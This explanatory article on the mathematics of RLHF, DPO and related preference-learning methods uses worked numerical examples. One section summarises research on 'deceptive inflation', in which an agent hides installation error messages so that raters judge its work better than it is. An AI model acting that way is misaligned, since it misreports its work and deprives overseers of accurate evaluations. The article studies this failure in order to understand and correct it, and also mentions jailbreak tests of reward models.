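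The right choice also depends on why the labels split. It may be that 60% of people always want coffee and 40% always want tea, or that everyone slightly prefers coffee and picks it 60% of the time. With one label per person, the two populations produce the same data. A policy that chooses coffee 98% of the time overrides a large minority in the first population, but in the second it nearly always gives everyone what they slightly prefer.

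### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model "hidden context". Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the reward model learns to give lower scores to responses that mention it, although the few students who need the information lose far more when it is left out than the others gain.

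"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that, with unlimited data and every pair equally likely to be compared, the fitted rewards rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. This ranking can differ from majority opinion. Suppose a user asks where a group should eat, and 60% of raters rank the steakhouse first, the pizzeria second and the salad bar third. The other 40% are vegetarians, who rank the pizzeria first, the salad bar second and the steakhouse third. The pizzeria gets the highest reward because it wins 70% of its comparisons on average and the steakhouse wins 60%, even though most raters prefer the steakhouse.

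| | Beats steakhouse | Beats pizzeria | Beats salad bar | Average | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steakhouse | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| Pizzeria | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| Salad bar | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

The pizzeria gets the highest reward, although 60% of raters prefer the steakhouse to everything else. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the target distribution gives the pizzeria a probability of more than 95%. If the data had not included the salad bar, the steakhouse would have had the higher reward.

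One could defend this outcome, since the pizzeria is nobody's last choice. But the comparisons do not show whether the vegetarians mildly dislike the steakhouse or cannot eat there at all. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons with hidden context, however many comparisons it has. The ranking is correct if the hidden factors act as independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. They also note that giving little weight to extreme preferences, as the Borda count tends to, can be an advantage, because catering to people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

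Voting rules also give people reasons to vote tactically. If the steakhouse's supporters falsely claim to prefer the salad bar to the pizzeria, the pizzeria's average falls to 40% and the steakhouse wins. Rawat's survey has adjacent sections on the design of feedback mechanisms and on social choice and whose preferences count.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested for hidden context in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They fitted reward models to each part and to the whole, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a language model into a harmful answer. The model fitted to the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 52.4% for the model fitted to the helpfulness data and 25.1% for the model fitted to both.

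Their remedy is to predict a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. A wide distribution suggests that hidden context affects the answer. Scoring each answer by the low end of its distribution cut the 25.1% to 13.4% in the better of two versions. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. These tests covered only reward models, so they do not show how a policy trained on the scores would behave.

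### Cyclic preferences and a different target

The restaurant example has a majority winner, but sometimes there is none. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) shows this with three raters, who rank three answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, yet A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that models like Bradley–Terry rule out such cycles by assumption, although they can occur.

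If raters see each pair equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward, so the target is the reference policy at any β. The fit also depends on how often each answer is sampled. If half the sampled answers are B and a quarter each are A and C, A gets the highest reward because it is compared with B so often. Munos and colleagues prove that this dependence arises whenever the Bradley–Terry model cannot fit the preferences exactly.

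They propose a different target. A preference model takes two answers and predicts how often people choose one over the other, with no reward in between. The target is the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π preferred to π′)

This is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies each give an answer and the policy whose answer people prefer wins. In the cycle, the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time. A policy that always gave A would lose two-thirds of its comparisons to one that always gave C.

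Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium reflects diverse preferences better than a reward-maximising policy, which picks a single answer and can switch to another after a tiny change in the population. A KL penalty softens that switch, since nearly equal rewards leave the RLHF target close to the reference. The equilibrium preserves variety only when no option beats all the others. In the restaurant example, it avoids the salad bar's odd influence but always recommends the steakhouse, even though the steakhouse beats each rival only 60% of the time.

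Their practical version adds a KL penalty with weight τ, which also guarantees a single equilibrium. For coffee and tea with a uniform reference, the odds of coffee are exp((0.6 − 0.5)/τ), so τ = 0.1 gives a 73/27 split. Reproducing the raters' split would again require choosing the right τ.

In a summarisation experiment by Munos and colleagues, the language model PaLM 2 Large judged the best Nash-trained model better than an RLHF baseline about 60% of the time. They warn that the comparison is not fair, because the two methods relied on different learned models. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves convergence for policies with adjustable parameters, a more realistic setting than a table of probabilities. It also finds that simple self-play, in which the policy competes against itself, may be unstable, and proposes a stabilised version.

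### Mislabelled pairs

Some labels are simply wrong, because a rater was distracted or clicked the wrong button. If a share ε of labels get flipped, the data show A winning with probability

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

where p is the true probability. With 10% of labels flipped, an answer that should win 90% of the time wins 82%, and the fitted difference falls from 2.20 to 1.52. An answer that should always win still wins only 90% of the time, so no fitted difference can exceed 2.20. Uniform flipping therefore preserves which answer of a pair looks better but compresses the largest differences most.

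Flips are unlikely to be uniform, since raters probably make more mistakes on long or difficult answers. If more than half the labels on a pair are wrong, the apparent preference reverses. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate a separate flip rate for each pair from the answers' lengths, their perplexity and the implicit rewards. A pair with an estimated rate of 50% has no effect on training, and above 50% training favours the answer that the rater rejected. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Gao, Alon and Metzler in which 10% more flipped labels lowered the trained model's win rate by 30%.

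This kind of correction depends on an assumption about what people really prefer. A would win 82% of comparisons if 90% of people prefer it and 10% of labels are flipped, but also if 82% prefer it and every label is right. Xu and colleagues assume that true preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that outside disturbances cause the flips. If that is wrong, the method may treat a minority's sincere choices as errors and reverse them.

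### What raters cannot see

Even careful raters who all agree can be wrong about an answer if they see only part of what the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies an agent that installs software while the rater reads only a log. The agent can run the installation with a setting that hides error messages.

Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 and skipping it is worth 0. A rater who sees an error message values the outcome at −5. A rater who sees nothing about the installation might think there is a 20% chance that it failed silently and an 80% chance that the agent skipped it, which averages to −1. Hiding the error raises the failure's apparent value from −5 to −1, and the fitted reward includes that gain. Collecting more comparisons only makes the estimate of this mistaken value more precise. DPO has the same problem because it fits the same choices.

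Lang and colleagues use the term deceptive inflation for a policy making its performance look better than it is. The opposite fault, overjustification, is doing the task less well in order to look good, such as filling the log with unwanted detail to prove that an installation worked. They prove that if RLHF's preferred policy is suboptimal under the true objective, and the truly best policy is suboptimal under RLHF's objective, then RLHF's policy must show at least one of these faults. This holds even when the reward model predicts raters' choices perfectly, so these faults are distinct from exploiting the reward model's errors.

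A developer who knew what raters see and believe could correct for the gaps in their knowledge. In four small simulated cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that modelled the rater's beliefs found it in three. It failed in the fourth because the comparisons did not contain enough information to identify the true reward function. In that case, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had hidden error messages, so the rater's choices determine only an average value for the two possibilities. A reward function that strongly favours hiding errors therefore fits the data as well as the true one.

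## How RLHF training approaches the target

RLHF approaches π* through many small updates, each based on a batch of answers from the current policy.

### From a prompt to a scored answer

RLHF starts with supervised fine-tuning, which supplies both the initial policy and π_ref. Some recipes for reasoning models skip this step and use the pretrained model as the reference, as Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) did in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*.

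Next, the developer uses the Bradley–Terry loss to fit a reward model to human comparisons. The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer outputs a single number instead of token probabilities.

In the training loop that follows, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores each finished answer, and the program subtracts the KL penalty token by token. In the banana example, training doubled the probability of "Bright". If the reward model gives "Bright yellow" a score of 1 and β is 0.1, then "Bright" receives a reward of −0.1 × log 2 = −0.07, "yellow" receives 0, and the end token receives the score of 1, for a total of 0.93.

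### Advantages and the clipped update

The score comes only at the end of the answer, so it does not show which tokens deserve credit. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that early RLHF systems used, trains a second network, the critic, to predict the total remaining reward from an unfinished answer. A token gets credit if the expected reward after it is higher than the critic predicted before it.

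| Token | Reward | Critic's estimate before | Critic's estimate after | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bright" | −0.07 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| "yellow" | 0 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| End token | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |

The surprise is the reward plus the change in the critic's estimate. A token's advantage is its own surprise plus all later surprises, each multiplied by a constant factor once for every token of distance. With a factor of 1, the advantages are 0.33, 0.30 and 0.10, and they rely on how this particular answer turned out. Each advantage is just the token's own surprise when the factor is 0, so it relies on the critic. Developers usually choose a value close to 1.

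The policy then changes to make tokens with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. For each token, PPO maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A ), where ρ = π(token) / π_old(token)

Here A is the advantage and π_old is the policy that generated the batch. When A is positive, raising ρ above 1.2 does not increase the objective further. *DAPO* loosened this 20% limit on each update. When A is negative, lowering ρ below 0.8 does not increase the objective further. Since π_old is replaced with every new batch, clipping limits how far the policy moves in one round. The KL penalty is always measured from the same π_ref, so it affects where the policy ends up.

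### GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without a critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each with the group's average:

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes four answers to a maths question and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a correct line in a wrong answer becomes less likely along with the mistake. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes no gradient for that question.

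GRPO uses less memory than PPO because it drops the critic. When Brantley and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO with a critic of the same size used 93% of the available GPU memory at its peak, and GRPO used 78%. Both runs took about 20 hours.

Dividing by the standard deviation, s, also changes the target. Only the ratio r/β matters, so each prompt effectively has its own KL coefficient, βs. The value of s is 0.5 for a question the policy gets right half the time and about 0.1 for one it gets right once in a hundred attempts, so the penalty is about five times weaker on the harder question. As the policy improves, s changes, so the target moves during training. Dr. GRPO, a later variant, leaves out the division.

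### Why the policy stops short of π*

The policy learns only from the answers it samples. If an excellent answer has a one-in-a-million probability under the policy, a batch of a thousand samples has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing it, however much weight π* gives it.

Sampling also adds noise. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) trained a simple policy with one adjustable score for each of 100 possible answers, so it could represent π* exactly. The policy's distance from π*, which they could compute, fell at first and then levelled off above zero. It levelled off lower with more samples per update. They used a constant step size, and shrinking it over time would probably also reduce the remaining distance.

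A language model has a further problem because it must choose each token before the rest of the answer exists. At every position, the target multiplies the reference probability of a token by the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the reference might continue from there. To match the target, the network must in effect estimate that average. Suppose the prompt is a 200-digit number and the reward is 1 for writing down one of its two 100-digit prime factors. A reference that guesses digits at random finds a given factor with probability about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, or e⁻²³⁰. At β = 0.001, the target multiplies the weight of right answers by e¹⁰⁰⁰, so a sample from the target is almost always a correct factor. No known network can do that, even though the formula for π* is well defined.

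Developers also stop training early, partly because the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the reference. Brantley and colleagues used β = 0.001 in the main stage of their method, A\*-PO. At that value, the target would solve practically every question that the reference ever solves. Their 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 62.8% to 76.2%. The model had not trained on these problems, so some of its shortfall from the target comes from imperfect generalisation to new prompts.

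The remaining distance to the target can be compared between runs without computing π*. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) measures it by the average reward minus the KL penalty, because this equals a constant minus β times KL(π ‖ π*). If two runs share the same prompts, reward, reference and β = 0.1, and they score 0.70 and 0.60, the first run's KL(π ‖ π*) is lower by exactly 1.

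### Reward and the square root of KL

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported that during RLHF training, reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, so doubling the gain in reward requires about four times the KL divergence.

The formula for π* gives this relationship if the rewards of the reference policy's answers follow a normal distribution. With standard deviation s, the target's average reward is higher than the reference's by s²/β, and its KL from the reference is s²/(2β²). Eliminating β gives

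gain in reward = s √(2 KL)

The curve can look quite different for other reward distributions. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) expresses the target's reward and KL in terms of the moment generating function of the reward under the reference, which depends on the whole reward distribution.

Right-or-wrong rewards are a clear counterexample to the square-root rule. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) shows that, with these rewards, the KL between two target policies depends only on how often each is right. If the reference is right once in a thousand attempts, a target that is right 10% of the time has a KL of 0.37 from the reference, and one that is right 50% of the time has a KL of 2.76. The second KL is 7.5 times as large, so the square-root rule predicts a gain 2.7 times as large, but the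 actual gain is five times as large.

A second reason the formula cannot predict the curve is that it describes where perfect runs with different values of β end, while Bai and colleagues measured a policy during training. A policy's style can drift in ways that raise the KL without increasing the reward. The targets give the highest possible reward at each KL, so a training curve can reach the targets' curve but never rise above it.

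### Three estimates of the penalty

Training code estimates the KL penalty from sampled tokens. Write w for π_ref(token)/π(token). Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimators:

- K1 = −log w
- K2 = ½ (log w)²
- K3 = w − 1 − log w

K1 is the log-ratio from the definition of KL. K3 adds w − 1, which reduces the noise without changing the average, because w − 1 averages to zero over the policy's own samples. Suppose the first token in the banana example is either "Bright", with probability 0.4 under the policy and 0.2 under the reference, or one other word.

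| | "Bright" | Other word | Average over the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.69 | −0.29 | 0.105 |
| K2 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.121 |
| K3 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.105 |

K1 and K3 both average to the true KL of 0.105, but individual K1 estimates can be positive or negative. Schulman tested the estimators on two normal distributions. With a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of K1 was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.4 times for K2 and K3. K2 was almost unbiased at that KL, but it was 25% too high when the true KL was 0.5. K3 looked like the best choice for measuring KL.

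### Why placement changes the gradient

Training needs more than the size of the penalty. It needs the gradient, which shows how the penalty changes as the network's weights change. For any estimator k, the gradient of its average has two parts:

∇E_π[k] = E_π[∇k] + E_π[k ∇log π]

The gradient of the expected KL estimate, k, has two parts. The first reflects how k changes for the tokens already sampled, and the second reflects how the policy's choice of tokens changes. Subtracting k from the reward, as OpenAI's InstructGPT did in 2022, gives only the second part. Adding k to the loss and differentiating it, as GRPO does, gives only the first.

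With K1 in the reward, the gradient omits a term that averages zero, so it is still correct. With K1 in the loss, only that term remains, so K1 adds noise but no penalty. K2 in the loss gives the correct gradient for a single choice, even though it is a biased estimate of the KL.

K3 in the loss gives the gradient of the opposite divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π). Tang and Munos show that the optimal policy is then

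π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (c − r(y))

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. In the A, B, C example at β = 1, this policy gives the three answers probabilities of 0.27, 0.25 and 0.48, while π* gives them 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The code has a well-defined target, but it is a different one from the target in the stated objective.

Using K3 as the KL penalty in the reward can push the policy further from the reference model. If training has reduced a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.01, the penalty should make the token more likely again. K1 is −3.9 for this token, so subtracting it raises the reward and has the intended effect. K3 is +45, so subtracting it greatly lowers the reward when the token is sampled and makes the token even less likely.

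In an answer with many tokens, an early token affects which tokens follow, and so how large the later penalties are. A penalty added to the loss token by token leaves out this effect, so it gives at best part of the gradient of the KL divergence between distributions over whole answers.

### Experiments with the estimators

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested how much these differences matter. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition maths questions, with an automatic check of the final answer as the reward. They sampled five answers of up to 1,024 tokens for each question and tried β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

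| Penalty | Average gradient | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | That of the opposite KL, token by token | Stable |

Llama's training was unstable with K1 in the loss at three of the four β values, while Qwen's was more stable. The two stable settings were K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss, and K1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores with K1 in the reward were higher than with K3 in the loss by a relative 6% on two maths tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the relative advantage was 16% on maths and 4% on the sciences.

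These results support using the correct gradient, but they don't fully explain the gap. Smaller values of β gave higher scores in both settings, and the same β may not restrain the policy equally in both. Shah and colleagues found that KL(π_ref ‖ π) stayed lower with K3 in the loss, so some of that setup's disadvantage may come from an effectively stronger penalty. They say their measurements do not account for the difference.

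They also tried asynchronous training, in which the policy learns from samples that an earlier version of it wrote. This saves time, but PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* states that K3 estimates the KL only on tokens sampled from the current policy. They trained Qwen3-4B on an arithmetic puzzle with β = 0.005, using samples that were 5, 10 or 20 updates old. Training was stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, but unstable in the other two settings and with no penalty.

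Tang and Munos found less difference when the policy stayed close to the reference. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same kind of maths questions with β = 0.001, and using K3 in the loss gave about as much reward at each KL as using the correct gradient. The two KL directions are nearly equal when the policy and reference are this close. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one. These two models started much further apart, and using K3 in the loss did little to reduce the intended KL.

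*EMA Policy Gradient* by Zhang and Ba (2026) recommends the opposite for long reasoning. Zhang and Ba put the penalty in the loss, token by token, because a penalty on the whole answer punishes each token for any divergence that comes after it. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with a search engine. A method with a whole-answer penalty averaged 10.6% across seven tests, compared with 31.2% for GRPO. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the placement of the penalty may explain only part of the gap.

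In a second, more informative comparison, Zhang and Ba computed the KL exactly over the most likely tokens at each position, which removes most of the sampling noise, and tried both directions. KL(π_ref ‖ π) gave an average of 42.3%, while the usual KL(π ‖ π_ref) gave 36.4%. The divergence that GRPO's code penalises by accident may therefore be more useful for some tasks. These runs also replaced the fixed reference with a moving average of the policy's recent weights, so they had no fixed π* to approach.

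Results from one kind of model may not carry over to another. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) studied diffusion language models, which do not generate text strictly from left to right. When the KL estimators were used in the loss, K3 was severely unstable and K2 was stable.

### Best-of-n sampling

A developer can also use the reward model without training the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the reference model generates n answers and the user sees the one with the highest reward. Lambert (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this leaves the model unchanged, but one can still measure the KL of the resulting distribution.

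Rank the reference's possible answers from worst to best, and let u be the share of its samples that score below a given answer. If there are no ties, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Taking the best of n multiplies the probability density at u by nuⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the chosen answers gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84. If several samples can be the same answer or have the same reward, the KL is lower, so the formula is an upper bound. The table applies best-of-16 to the A, B, C example and compares it with the RLHF target that has the same KL.

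| | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 0.0003 | 0.185 | 0.815 | 1.81 | 1.62 |
| π* at β = 0.35 | 0.017 | 0.145 | 0.838 | 1.82 | 1.62 |

The two distributions differ, but best-of-16 gets almost as much reward for the same KL. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) shows that they are identical if each answer's shortfall from the maximum reward follows an exponential distribution with the right scale. A variant that draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution comes even closer in general. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its KL is within about 0.007 of the optimum.

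With a right-or-wrong reward, best-of-n matches π* exactly for each prompt, because it raises the odds of a right answer and keeps the proportions among the right answers. The matching β varies between prompts, depending on how often the reference policy is right. For best-of-4, β is 0.37 when the reference policy is right half the time and 0.71 when it is right once in a hundred attempts.

The drawback of best-of-n sampling is that it has to generate n answers for every user request. The KL also grows only with the logarithm of n, so reaching a KL of 10 would take about 60,000 samples per request. Training uses its extra compute only once and can move the policy further.

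### Training towards an explicit target

Another approach computes the improved probabilities for a few candidate answers and trains the policy to match them. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *DDO-RM*, start from the policy's relative probabilities p for the candidates and set

q_i ∝ p_i exp(ηr_i/τ)

where η is a step size and τ a temperature. They then minimise the cross-entropy between q and the policy's current probabilities, as in supervised learning. If the policy is split evenly between two candidates with rewards of 1 and 0, and η/τ = 1, the new target is 73/27.

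This is the idealised update described earlier for training without a KL term, applied to a handful of candidates, so only the number and size of the updates limit the drift from π_ref. The method compares candidates by their average log-probability per token, so a 10-token and a 20-token answer that both average −0.5 count as equally likely, although the policy is e⁵ (about 148) times as likely to write the shorter one. Because q covers only the candidates, matching it does not determine how much probability the policy gives to all other answers.

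The evidence for DDO-RM is limited. Zhang and colleagues tested it on one small model, Pythia-410M, with two candidates per prompt and three random seeds. They compared it only with DPO, which uses no reward model, and they say a comparison with PPO using the same reward model would be fairer.

A\*-PO keeps the link to the original target. At π*, every answer satisfies

β log( π*(y)/π_ref(y) ) = r(y) − β log Z

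Brantley and colleagues first estimate β log Z for each prompt from eight reference answers, then train the policy by least squares to make the two sides equal, using one new answer per prompt. If the estimate of Z is exact, π* gives zero error whichever policy supplies the answers. The estimate is poor when the reference rarely succeeds, since eight samples may contain no right answer. To smooth the estimate, they use β = 0.5 in the first stage and 0.001 in the second, so the two stages do not have exactly the same target. Their 7-billion-parameter model trained in 11 hours, about half the time PPO or GRPO took, with similar accuracy and a lower KL from the reference.

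## Direct preference optimisation and the conditions for matching RLHF

DPO derives its loss by rearranging the formula for π* to express the reward in terms of the policy. The argument for using it in place of RLHF depends on the two methods having the same optimal policy.

### From the target formula to a loss

Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

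Nobody can compute the last term for a language model, because Z sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels:

P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ( β log( π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

*Direct Preference Optimization* replaces π* in this expression with the policy being trained, π, and minimises the average of

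−log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

This is the reward-model loss from RLHF, computed with the implicit reward β log(π/π_ref). Each comparison requires four log-probabilities, for two answers under two models. The policy doesn't have to generate any text during training.

The A, B, C example shows the cancellation. At β = 1, the target and its implicit rewards are as follows.

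| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Target π* | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Implicit reward, log(π*/π_ref) | −0.77 | 0.23 | 1.23 |
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Each implicit reward is below the true reward by log Z = 0.77. The difference in implicit reward between C and A is 1.23 + 0.77 = 2, which equals the true difference.

*Direct Preference Optimization* proves that for every reward function, some policy expresses it in this way, up to a constant for each prompt. Conversely, every policy is the exact RLHF target for its own implicit reward, so if a DPO policy differs from π*, its implicit reward must be wrong. An RLHF run, as the previous section showed, can stop short of π* even with the right reward.

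An early experiment suggests this can be an advantage. *Direct Preference Optimization* trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every KL, even when PPO trained on the classifier's scores. No policy can get more reward at a given KL than the exact target policy does, so the PPO runs must have fallen short of their targets.

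### What each comparison does to the policy

The gradient of the loss raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the push is β times a weight,

σ( implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w )

At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so every implicit reward is zero and every comparison has a weight of one half. The weight approaches 1 when the rejected response's implicit reward is far above the preferred response's, and 0 when it is far below.

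These weights determine where training stops. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer C to A in 88% of comparisons. Once the implicit reward difference reaches 2, comparisons that C wins have a weight of 0.12 and those that A wins have a weight of 0.88. The total pushes towards C and A are then 0.88 × 0.12 and 0.12 × 0.88, so they cancel. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports that a version without the weights can cause a language model to degenerate.

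DPO and RLHF can agree even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) that the two methods have the same optimal policies whenever some finite reward minimises the Bradley–Terry loss. In the restaurant example, DPO would therefore recommend the pizzeria as often as RLHF would, although most raters prefer the steakhouse.

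This proof assumes that the policy can represent any distribution, that the comparisons cover all the answers, and that optimisation reaches the exact optimum. It also assumes that the loss has a finite minimiser, which is often not true for real datasets.

### When one answer always wins

If people prefer one answer to another every time, no finite difference in reward fits the data exactly. A difference of 5 implies that they prefer it 99.3% of the time, and a difference of 10 implies 99.995%, so the loss keeps falling as the difference grows. In the limit, the policy never gives the losing answer. A larger β does not prevent this, because an infinite difference in reward outweighs any finite penalty.

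Small samples are often unanimous even when people are divided. If 80% of people prefer an answer, three labels all favour it with probability 0.8³, or 51%. With one label per pair, as in the Anthropic dialogue data that the DPO paper used, the sample is always unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained a small policy on three answers, with one comparison per pair, and one answer won both of its comparisons. DPO moved all the probability to that answer at every β they tried. If an answer loses and never wins, its probability goes to zero.

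RLHF fits its reward model with the same loss, so its ideal reward is also infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is safer in practice because developers regularise the reward model and it never fits the labels perfectly. Suppose the reward model rates one answer 3 points above another that is equally likely under the reference. The target then splits 95/5 between them at β = 1 and 73/27 at β = 3, so β still has an effect. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) likewise describes the learned reward as an important source of regularisation that DPO gives up.

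The advantage is a matter of degree. If a developer stops DPO when its implicit reward difference is 3, the policy has the same 95/5 or 73/27 split. A network trained on many similar prompts can also learn that people disagree, even though it sees each pair only once. DPO goes wrong when training continues long enough for the policy to memorise individual labels, and nothing in its loss stops training before then.

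Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which uses the probability of winning as the reward. An answer's reward is how often people prefer it to a random answer from the policy μ that supplied the data, so it always lies between 0 and 1. The target is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( P(y preferred to μ) / β )

and the loss for a single comparison is

( log( π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ) − log( π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) ) − 1/(2β) )²

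DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios grows, while IPO trains the gap towards a fixed value. When one of two answers always wins, and the reference policy and the sampling are both uniform, IPO gives the winner a probability of σ(1/(2β)), which is 51% at β = 10, 62% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1. DPO pushes that probability towards 100% at all three values of β.

IPO has a different target from RLHF, even when the Bradley–Terry model is true. In the A, B, C example at β = 1, with data sampled from the reference policy, the IPO target is 0.53, 0.33 and 0.13, while the RLHF target is 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that the IPO optimum depends on the sampling strategy as well as on the preferences and the reference. By contrast, with full data from the Bradley–Terry model and a flexible enough policy, DPO's optimum does not depend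 on how often each pair appears.

### When the policy cannot express the target

A language model has billions of parameters, but there are far more possible answers, so the model cannot represent every distribution over answers. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that this limitation can make DPO lower the expected reward, even with unlimited clean data and perfect optimisation.

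Their example has three answers, which we can call Good, Best and Bad, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy is the uniform one at θ = 0. Raising θ makes Good more likely and Best less likely, and no value of θ makes both more likely than Bad.

Now suppose nearly all the comparisons are between Good and Bad. People prefer Good 73% of the time, so DPO trains the policy to make Good's implicit reward 1 higher than Bad's. With β = 1 this means θ = 1, and Best loses most of its probability as a side effect. The few comparisons that involve Best have too little weight to prevent this.

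| | Good | Best | Bad | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons Good against Bad | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers of all three comparisons | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| RLHF with the correct reward | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

In the second row, DPO ends up worse than the untrained reference. With balanced data, it moves the policy in the right direction but gets less reward than RLHF with the same one-parameter policy.

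RLHF does better because its reward model does not share the policy's limits. The reward model can learn all three rewards from the same comparisons, provided each kind of comparison appears often enough. The second stage then finds the best available policy. DPO instead searches only the implicit rewards that the policy can express and finds the one that best predicts the comparisons, so it gives most weight to the pairs that raters saw most often. Gopalan and colleagues describe this as projecting the true reward onto that set of rewards.

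Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of every answer in the data. The offsets can explain preferences that the policy cannot express. Left unrestricted, they could explain all the preferences, and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore requires the offsets to have no influence on which way the policy should move. To a first approximation this means that

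Σ π_ref(y) δ(y) ∇log π_ref(y) = 0

where δ(y) is the offset and the gradient is with respect to the policy's parameters. In the example, the condition forces Good and Best to have the same offset. Raising both by 1.5 relative to Bad fits every comparison exactly with θ = −0.5. The policy then gives Good 0.19, Best 0.51 and Bad 0.31, with an average reward of 1.20, whatever the proportions of the three comparisons. This still falls short of RLHF's 1.42, because the approximation is accurate only for large β, where the policy stays close to the reference.

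In a real model, AuxDPO estimates this condition from the dataset and enforces it with a penalty. Each comparison has two offsets, and the model usually has far more parameters than there are comparisons, so the gradients of different answers may be linearly independent. If they are, only offsets of zero satisfy the condition exactly, and those make AuxDPO identical to DPO. Any difference between the two methods would then depend on how loosely the penalty enforces the condition.

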